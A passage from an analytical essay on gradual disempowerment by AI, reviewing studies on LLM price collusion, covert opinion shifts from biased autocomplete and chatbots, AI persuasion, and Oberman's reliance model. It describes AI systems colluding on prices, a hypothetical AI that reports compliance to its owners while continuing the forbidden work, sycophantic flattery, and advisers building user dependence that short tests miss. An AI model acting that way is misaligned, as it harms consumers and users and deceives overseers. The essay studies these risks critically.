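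In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a report mostly on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why such a process might be hard to reverse. AI systems start by writing emails and go on to manage departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace, organisations need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods, much as switching off the power grid would. No government could remove AI from its army without leaving itself open to better-equipped rivals. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. These AI workers would then do almost everything, and they would not want people to reverse the change.

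However, people can depend on something and still control it. People can't do without electricity, but governments can regulate power companies, change their prices or nationalise them. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues show why people might be unable to switch AI off. To show that people would also be unable to redirect it, they would need to explain why authorities could no longer understand or enforce their own rules. They argue that commerce would move too fast for people to follow. That may be true of some markets, but governments can also slow markets down, despite the drawbacks.

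### Prices that nobody agreed on

Nobody can run an experiment on a whole society, but economists have studied a small case in which separate decisions produce a result that nobody agreed on. Sellers who collude keep prices above the competitive level, usually by talking to one another. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could keep prices high without communicating. These programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real companies would use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extends this work to language models, which don't need such training.

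Sellers in these experiments might avoid competing because they can both earn more that way. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In the model of demand that Fish and colleagues use, ordinary competition leads both firms to charge $1.47, and each earns about $22 per period. If both charge $1.92, the price a single owner of both firms would choose, each earns about $34. But each firm is then tempted to undercut the other. If one lowers its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, the first earns $41 and the second $20.

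In a market that lasted for one period, both would undercut. If they meet repeatedly, the firm that lost customers can punish the other by dropping its own price to $1.47 for a period before going back to $1.92. The firm that undercut then earns 41 + 22 = $63 over two periods, instead of the 34 + 34 = $68 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If the punishment lasts for ever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

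*δ* ≥ (41 − 34) / (41 − 22) ≈ 0.4

where *δ* is the weight that a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Neither firm has to say anything to the other. Each only has to expect that the other will answer a low price with a low price and a high price with a high one.

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other in 42 runs of 300 periods each. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer. Prices ended up above the competitive level. In half of the runs, the instructions added that lower prices usually increase sales. In the other half, they repeated the importance of profit instead, and the two copies' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily choose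 the second wording without thinking about collusion.

The models tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars probably contributed to the high prices. It may not have been the main cause, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

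Real markets usually have more varied sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much this matters, mainly with the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models with the same data | 22% |
| One patient model and one that pursues short-term profit | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
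| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Collusion got worse with a third seller but almost disappeared with a fifth. It also weakened when Keppo and colleagues set a language model against an older type of learning program, although Fish and colleagues report that their results held when firms used different algorithms. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. So variety often protects customers, but not every kind does. Independent sellers may also be less varied than they seem if they buy their models from the same few companies.

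Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products, again without communicating.

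These studies make it more plausible that a harmful result can emerge without a plan, but they provide little support for the rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Pricing algorithms harm customers when competition is too weak, and a few more competitors usually solve the problem. But gradual disempowerment depends on competition so fierce that nobody can afford to keep people in their jobs, and more competitors would make it worse. High prices are also much easier to reverse than disempowerment, because the firms' owners can change the instructions and the authorities know whom to question. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

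### Where the power goes

Most people could lose their influence without anybody else gaining it. The influence could go to a few owners of AI, which would concentrate power in human hands, but it could also go to many AI systems or to institutions that no longer serve anybody.

Owners of AI systems have the best chance of gaining power early on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. At that stage, much of the income that used to go to workers would go to whoever owned the best systems, and governments would come to depend on those owners for taxes and weapons. That would be an emergent concentration of power. In several oil states, revenue similarly strengthened the ruling family that controlled it, although AI systems differ from oil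 fields in that they can make decisions for their owners.

Owners might also lose their influence to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs who made better use of the new technology. Christiano imagined investors who own ever more valuable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. Critch and Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. Once these companies can supply everything they need, they no longer depend on human workers or customers.

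In the third case, a company keeps growing or a state keeps strengthening itself, although no person wants the result and no AI system has chosen it. The shops that set Ana's rota were a small example, since none could afford to be the only one offering steadier hours. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could pursue their own survival in this way once they no longer needed their citizens.

One can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if the owners changed their minds. Suppose the main shareholders of a large AI company told it to stop replacing hospital staff. If hospitals then kept their staff, the shareholders had the power to decide. If the company's AI systems reported that they had complied but kept replacing staff, the AI systems had that power. If the company stopped but competitors took over its contracts and the staff lost their jobs anyway, nobody had that power.

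The last two results would reveal a power shift. The shift might not last, though, because owners who see that competition prevents them from deciding anything have a good reason to end the competition. They could merge with their competitors or persuade the government to license only a few companies. Whoever won could ignore the pressures that had constrained everyone before, and choose whether to keep people in hospitals. So a process that nobody directs could still produce a ruler, and it would already have removed many of the checks that once limited rulers.

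### Whether loyal AI delegates would preserve people's influence

A serious objection is that people might keep their influence over institutions without being needed as workers if everyone had a capable AI system that was loyal to them. This delegate could read draft laws, compare the advice of different companies, warn its user about manipulation and negotiate for them. If people noticed that they were losing influence, they could use their delegates to work out why and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves include AI delegates among their possible remedies.

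Their main reply is that a loyal adviser doesn't change its user's incentives. Suppose a hundred firms are deciding whether to replace their staff with AI. Each firm that does so saves $1 million, but its former staff spend less, which costs each of the hundred firms $20,000. A firm that automates therefore gains $980,000, whatever the others do, and a loyal adviser would correctly tell it to go ahead. If all hundred firms follow this advice, each saves $1 million but loses $2 million, so they all end up worse off even though their advisers served them well. People who want to preserve human influence would face the same problem if each of them gained by giving up a little of it.

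Delegates may also be unequal. Someone who has lost his salary can't pay for as good a delegate as a large company can, and companies may keep their best models for themselves. A delegate that must explain everything to its user and wait for his approval will be slower than one that doesn't. People would have to secure good delegates while they still had the money and votes to do so.

However, delegates might make it much easier for people to act together. The hundred firms would all gain from an agreement not to automate, and AI systems could negotiate one quickly and check that everyone kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues want more research into tools for this kind of bargaining. But each firm would still gain by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it. Within a country, the government could pass a law that bound all hundred firms. No such authority exists between countries,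 and a country that held back alone might fall behind the others. Even within a country, the delegates would depend on the government still responding to its citizens.

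## How AI systems can shift opinions without people noticing

A government can respond to its citizens and still serve someone else, if that person can shape what the citizens want. In the Apex scenario, this happens when people ask their AI advisers about the merger. They might fail to notice that the advice favours one side, that their own opinion has changed, or that somebody chose which side the advice would favour. Most experiments on AI influence bear on the slant and the change of opinion. They provide little evidence about whether people could trace the influence to anyone, because the researchers usually chose the side themselves.

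### Sentences that finish themselves

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people on an AI writing program that suggested how to continue a sentence, as many email programs do. The suggestions had a political slant. Users' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most users were unaware of this.

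*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing on their own. Everyone then took a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

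The second experiment used GPT-4 and recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. Again, people who wrote with the AI shifted their opinions towards the positions it suggested, while those who wrote without it did not.

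According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Some of them may have been right, since an average shift of half a point could mean that half the users moved by a whole point and the rest didn't move. Even a careful person would have had trouble judging whether they had been influenced, because nobody can observe what they would have thought without the assistant. Even so, the experiments show that a group can change its mind without most of its members knowing, which is what matters for politics.

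In the first experiment, about 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions still shifted towards its position. These people chose to refuse, so they were not a random sample. But people who disagreed with the AI were probably more likely to refuse, which should have made the shift harder to detect.

Nobody yet knows why the shift happens. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who write with AI, found that they stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the AI's suggestions. This fits the last explanation best. It could also explain why people who rejected every suggestion changed their opinions, since they still had to consider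 each one.

Another experiment found the same basic effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that argued it was good, and others had one that argued it was bad. The assistant affected both the opinions in people's posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. However, the two research teams overlapped, and both measured opinions shortly after people had finished writing.

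### A slant that nobody put there

In these writing experiments, the researchers biased the AI on purpose. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, show how a bias can also arise and spread without anyone intending it. They first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

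The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random, except that 53% of them were "more sad". A program could then match at most 53% of the answers, by answering "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on answers like these, it did that. When they trained it on nearly accurate answers with the same slight bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

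A new group of people then did the task with the program's help. In each round, they gave an answer, saw the program's, and could change theirs, which they did about a third of the time when the two differed. Over 300 rounds, even the answers they gave before seeing the program's became more biased, with "more sad" rising from 51% of answers in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last. Before they started working with the program, they had quickly corrected a slight bias of their own. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The program also had less influence when Glickman and Sharot told participants that its answers came from a human.

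Across the experiments, which involved 1,401 people, participants often didn't realise how far the AI had influenced them. But a half-second judgement about faces is easier to change than an opinion about the death penalty, which people can defend with reasons and which their friends may share. The influence could also help, since people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate. The result matters mostly because it shows that influence can build up over repeated use, and that an investigator might find no person behind it.

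### A feed that changes whom people follow

Field experiments on social media are the best evidence on longer exposure, because few people spend weeks in a laboratory. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 American users of X that lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. About three-quarters already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it.

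Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Across all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

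Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. The sample for this test was about three times as large, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the null result. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

The accounts people followed help explain why the effect lasted. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they saw there. About 12% of people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. For people who had switched, that feed would have contained 60% more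 posts by conservative accounts.

The influence therefore came to work through people's own choices. Users knew which feed they were on, but someone who later wondered why they saw so many activists could truthfully say they had chosen to follow those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues' article does not report whether users noticed a change in their views, so it is weaker evidence on awareness than the autocomplete experiments.

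An investigator might conclude too easily that a platform has not shifted its users' opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content that people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the experiment tested only the removal of an algorithm. If Meta's algorithms had already changed whom people followed, switching them off might not have reversed their influence.

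That explanation is plausible but unproven. Facebook's algorithm may have had less political effect than X's. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it. Studies in which people stopped using Facebook offer the explanation some support. In one from 2018, stopping reduced political polarisation. The comparison within X also has a weakness. The people for whom the algorithm was switched on had originally chosen the chronological feed, while most of the others had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for the two groups' differences in age and education, but not for any difference in how much people wanted to control what they read.

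Elon Musk owned X during the experiment, but the results don't show that he ordered the slant. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the company. The algorithm also favours posts that attract likes and comments, and promoting whatever engages people can produce a political slant that nobody intended. An owner who liked that slant could keep it by leaving the algorithm unchanged.

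### A slant that shows only in comparison

Chatbots answer one person at a time, so users rarely see what someone with the opposite question would have got. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) say a model has covert political bias if it handles matching topics from the two sides of politics differently. For example, they asked GPT-5.5 for a strong critique of Christianity and one of Islam. The model wrote a long list of harms that Christianity had caused. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered a shorter list and attributed many of the harms to extremists or to particular interpretations. A user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

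Phan and colleagues made many such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and the right to bear arms. For each topic, they asked each model for both favourable and unfavourable answers. Another language model then compared the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side, and scored the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Phan and colleagues call the average score sentiment consistency, and 100% would mean no bias in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.3 25%. The best commercial model tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored only 47%.

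A model could avoid bias by giving everyone a vague answer, so a second measure scores how helpful each answer is. Phan and colleagues call it helpfulness consistency, which is misleading because it averages the scores of individual answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both.

The sentiment scores also depend on what counts as a matching pair. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair writer would not describe them in identical terms. The scores depend on the judge's standard of balance too. The judge was itself a language model, GPT-5.5, although the ranking of models stayed the same when other models did the judging. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much any of them manipulates people. *PowerBench* also swapped the sides in its requests and found only slight differences,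 but it counted refusals, so it would miss a model that answers both requests but writes one answer more grudgingly.

Phan and colleagues tested models, not readers, so their results don't show whether these differences change anyone's mind, but they do show why users would find them hard to notice. Other evidence suggests that people are poor judges of a chatbot's fairness even when the bias is obvious. *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience magazine, reports on a 2026 study in *Science* of 11 models, which endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did. Users trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the users' own views. If people mistake agreement for fairness, a ruler's AI could gain their trust by agreeing with them on most issues and differ only on the few that mattered to the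 ruler.

An auditor can easily ask both questions, although users don't. Phan and colleagues also showed that companies could reduce the problem. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, and its sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested.

### Persuasion in plain sight

An AI system can change people's opinions without hiding that it is trying to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people argue about politics by text message with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their minds. Anyone in such a conversation can see that the other side is making a case. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

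In the first, people rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved them about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. Ordinary people who worked as persuaders moved them 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament moved them 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, managed 8.3, although they had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI also persuaded 48% of the people who had initially opposed the policy, while the groups of human persuaders persuaded between 24% and 34%.

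The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at a human pace. That advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide quickly, and less from special insight into people.

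The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to the charity Save the Children. But the experiments covered only text, and canvassers normally work in person, on doorsteps and in the street.

Unlike users of biased autocomplete, people who know that someone is arguing with them can look for the other side's case, and a rival can supply it. But knowing this may not help them much if only one side has access to the best AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable systems could beat rivals with stronger arguments. Each conversation in their experiments had only one persuader, so they did not test what happens when two equally good systems argue opposite cases.

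### Why some warnings work

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some users about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in users' opinions. Two other studies found that warnings do help people resist chatbots' influence.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk each person out of one such belief in three rounds of conversation. Some people first read a warning that the model had learned from sources biased against their own party. For others, the warning also included facts about the political sympathies of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam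 Altman, and a photo of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

Without a warning, the chatbot reduced people's agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but their agreement still fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger benefit from warning people. In two studies with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued about housing or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the person's initial view. Some people first read a few sentences explaining that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. This warning cut the change in opinion by 46%. Also telling people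 which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

The warning's true benefit may be even larger. People who start with extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot usually argued against people's initial views, some of the change in the unwarned group was probably this drift rather than persuasion. If so, the warning could have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

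| Study | Task | What the warning said | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing with autocomplete | The assistant is biased | No detectable reduction |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation | AI systems may have some bias, in no particular direction | Less reduction than with either partisan warning |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation | The model is biased against your party | 23% or 28% smaller |
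| Orchinik and Rand | Conversation | AI can be instructed to persuade or manipulate you | 46% smaller |

The difference is most likely due to the task. A chatbot's arguments are separate from the user's thoughts, so a warned user can dispute them, as people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study did. An autocomplete suggestion appears while the user is in the middle of writing a sentence. A warning might make her reject it, but in the first autocomplete experiment, the opinions of people who rejected every suggestion still shifted.

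The wording of a warning may also matter. Science News compares the warning in the autocomplete study to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. Such a notice prompts people to check facts, which does little against a one-sided but accurate argument. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead described a motive. This difference would also explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice about unspecified bias had less effect than their partisan ones.

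Chance could account for part of the gap. A warning that cut a half-point shift by 28% would have made a difference of only 0.14 points, which an experiment that divided 1,097 people into several groups could easily have missed. The experiment would have been more likely to detect a reduction as large as Orchinik and Rand's. Researchers could settle the matter by showing Orchinik and Rand's warning to people who write with biased autocomplete, but none of these studies did so.

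Warnings can also do harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong. A ruler could use the same method to discredit an honest AI adviser. The public also gets a warning only if somebody who knows of a slant speaks up. While parties compete, their politicians will readily do this, as Republicans already do when they attack "woke AI", but a state that censored its critics could prevent it.

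### Whether influence can hide itself

Warnings rely on people minding that something has influenced them. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* argues that AI could eventually remove this safeguard too. In steps, the argument is:

1. People judge changes in their culture by their own values.
2. They get many of these values from the same culture.
3. AI systems increasingly produce cultural works, select what people see and take part in the conversations through which people form their values.
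4. AI could therefore change people's values along with the culture that they use those values to judge.
5. People might then feel no loss and see nothing to resist.

Sahoo argues that people know when they have lost a job but experience a change in their values only as wanting different things. This resembles Lukes's third view of power, in which the powerful shape what people want, except that here nobody has to do the shaping.

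The autocomplete experiments support the conclusion that influence can go unnoticed, but not Sahoo's explanation of it. Users didn't notice the shift after writing one short essay, and their basic values are unlikely to have changed in that time. They couldn't tell what had caused their opinions. People in this position might still object strongly if they found out, whereas people whose values had changed might not mind.

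The experiment on X fits a more limited version of the argument. Opinions about current events moved within weeks, but party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not. If deeper commitments change more slowly, people can still use them, at least for a while, to judge the influence on their other opinions. The result also conflicts with *Memetic Capture*'s claim that social media algorithms have already proved able to radicalise politics across whole societies. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor the researchers who worked with Meta found that switching a feed algorithm on or off affected polarisation.

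People can also use some of their values to correct others. Many abolitionists condemned slavery using religious and political ideals they had learned growing up in societies that accepted it. To leave people with no standard for criticism, AI would have to change all their relevant values in compatible ways. That would be easier if most people got their news, entertainment and company from a few similar systems.

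A more basic difficulty is that Sahoo's definition of memetic capture includes people's inability to recognise it. Anyone who complains about AI's influence on culture is then evidence that capture is incomplete, while silence fits both capture and contentment. Wolfinger made much the same complaint about earlier theories of hidden power. Sahoo's answer is to measure AI's role from outside, without asking people how they feel about it. The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index is

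*I* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*

*P* is the share of widely consumed cultural works that humans mainly created. *S* is the share of decisions about what people see that are made by humans. *R* measures how much people interact with one another instead of with AI. *D* measures how diverse AI's cultural output is compared with what people produced before. The weights add up to 1. If all four weights were equal and a country scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, its index would be 0.6.

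Such an index could reveal a trend that nobody had noticed. Regulators would have to investigate if any of the four measures fell by more than a set amount within a year. That rule would miss a slow decline, because if the limit were five points, a measure could fall by four points every year for a decade without triggering an investigation. The proposal also includes warning thresholds, set by panels of randomly selected citizens, which could catch such a decline. But if AI had already changed what citizens valued, the panels might set the thresholds too low, which is why Sahoo wants them in place early.

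But the index doesn't measure concentrated power. A country where one company's AI selected all the news would score the same on *S* as one where a thousand competing systems did. A country where one family owned every newspaper could get a perfect score because the editors were human.

### From a changed opinion to a governed society

Anyone who wanted to rule through this kind of influence would have to make it last. Dolan notes that the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects, and that nobody knows whether the shift fades or builds up over months of use. Glickman and Sharot's participants became steadily more biased, but within a single task. The accounts people followed on X suggest how an effect could outlast its cause, though over weeks rather than years. Even an influence that faded within days could matter if people used the same assistant every day, especially if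 they came to rely on it more as they used it.

Competing sources could cancel out much of the effect. Suppose everyone in a country writes with one of two assistants, which push opinion on some policy by half a point in opposite directions. If each has half the users, average opinion does not move, although people end up further apart. If one has 90% of the users, the average moves by

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 points

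This assumes that the two effects are equally strong and that people don't influence one another. Even so, it shows why the same bias matters much more when one company has nearly the whole market.

Small shifts in opinion can decide close elections. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that flipping an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. But tipping an election would not give a company control of the winner, and changing a policy that a large majority supported would require persuading far more people. A company might have more success with issues that few people know much about, such as a merger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

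A ruler would also have to keep pushing opinion in the same direction, which would make the bias easier to find. Phan and colleagues' method needs only pairs of questions, and a tester can ask thousands of them cheaply. A very small bias would take more pairs to detect but would also change fewer minds. The method works only if the tester gets the same answers as everyone else. If a company adapted its model's answers to what it knew about each user, a tester might see balanced answers while tenants in Pennsylvania saw biased ones.

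## How growing reliance turns advice into control

Slanted advice has little effect on someone who checks every answer. But checking takes effort, and people may stop once the advice has been right often enough. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver cannot work out the route without help, though they still want to go to the same places and nobody has forced anything on them. Oberman's mathematical model describes how such a habit grows and what people lose by it.

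### How the habit grows

The central quantity is *ε*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If *ε* is 0, the person ignores the adviser. If it is 1, the adviser in effect acts through them. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

*P*(next situation) = (1 − *ε*) × *T*₀ + *ε* × *D*

*T*₀ is the probability of that situation if the person acts on their own, and *D* is its probability if they do what the adviser recommends. Reliance itself changes from round to round:

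*ε*(next round) = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

The rate *η* measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance. It applies only to behaviour that is still independent. The rate *δ* measures how fast reliance fades.

Suppose *η* is 0.10, *δ* is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance at all. Then *ε* is 0.10 after one round, 0.185 after two and 0.51 after nine. Growth slows because there is less and less independent behaviour left to convert, and it stops when gains and losses balance:

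0.10 × (1 − *ε*) = 0.05 × *ε*, so *ε* = *η* / (*η* + *δ*) = 2/3

Reliance rises past one third after five rounds. If the adviser stopped building it, reliance would take 14 rounds to fall from two thirds to one third.

These rates are illustrative, and Oberman calls the equation a caricature. The equation also uses one number for all of a person's behaviour, even though someone who follows an assistant's directions without question might never let it choose their doctor.

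### What a person can still secure

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says, an approach that draws on Pettit's idea of non-domination. This guarantee is the value left when the person picks the best plan they can and the adviser sends the messages that damage it most. Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as *ε* grows, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have chosen.

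In the simplest case, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy one, worth 0. On their own, they always do the hard task. If the adviser always recommended the easy one, they would do the hard one in only 1 − *ε* of the rounds. If *ε* is two thirds, their guarantee is one third.

Suppose the adviser always recommends the hard task. The person does it every time, just as they did before they had an adviser, so they have no reason to feel they have lost anything. But Oberman writes that the adviser's kindness does not restore the person's guarantee, which is still one third because two thirds of what they do would change if the advice changed.

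However, this calculation holds *ε* fixed. If an adviser suddenly recommended the wrong task every day, a real person might notice and stop listening. The guarantee therefore measures power well only if people are slow to notice bad advice or find it hard to act without advice.

### When building reliance pays

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so Oberman also works out what an adviser would do if it maximised its users' approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for example through flattery. The less helpful answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, and because reliant users second-guess the adviser less, approval is 0.01 higher in every later round. In this example reliance doesn't fade, and approval in each round counts for 95% as much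 as approval in the round before.

A reliance-building answer in the first round then brings in later approval worth

- 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097 if the relationship lasts fifteen rounds
- 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.102 if it lasts sixteen

The answer lowers the system's reward by 0.1, and later gains outweigh that loss over sixteen rounds but not over fifteen. If each such answer built reliance ten times as fast, three rounds would be enough. The example matters because the system and its rewards are the same whether the interaction lasts fifteen rounds or sixteen. A company could test an assistant in short sessions, find that it simply answered questions, and then release a version that remembers its users for years and makes them dependent, even if nobody at the company wanted this.

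### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people's wants stay the same, but the autocomplete experiments suggest that AI can also shift opinions. Someone whose wants had moved towards the adviser's might follow its advice without feeling that they were deferring to it, so the model may understate the loss.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It has only one adviser, so the person can't compare the adviser's answers with a competitor's. It also leaves out people who reason from advice instead of just following or ignoring it. A driver whose assistant suggests an odd turn might infer there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who use advice this way can become better at getting what they want.

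Reliance in Oberman's model doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. Oberman made this assumption to study the worst case. Whether the assumption is realistic depends on what people do when the advice fails.

### When the advice fails

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to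 the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students turned away from a bad adviser, but only if somebody told them it was bad. Otherwise, its record made no clear difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The assistant's answer alone, without a conversation, persuaded far fewer people, so the arguments probably helped to hide the poor record.

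These results support only part of Oberman's model. When students did not find out the correct answers, their reliance was already high in the first conversation and did not grow with use. But when students did find out, an assistant that was always right became more persuasive. It persuaded them in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. These students resemble Oberman's driver, who finds out every day whether the directions worked. Voters rarely get such clear feedback. A voter who supported a merger on an assistant's advice may never learn whether the country would have done better without it.

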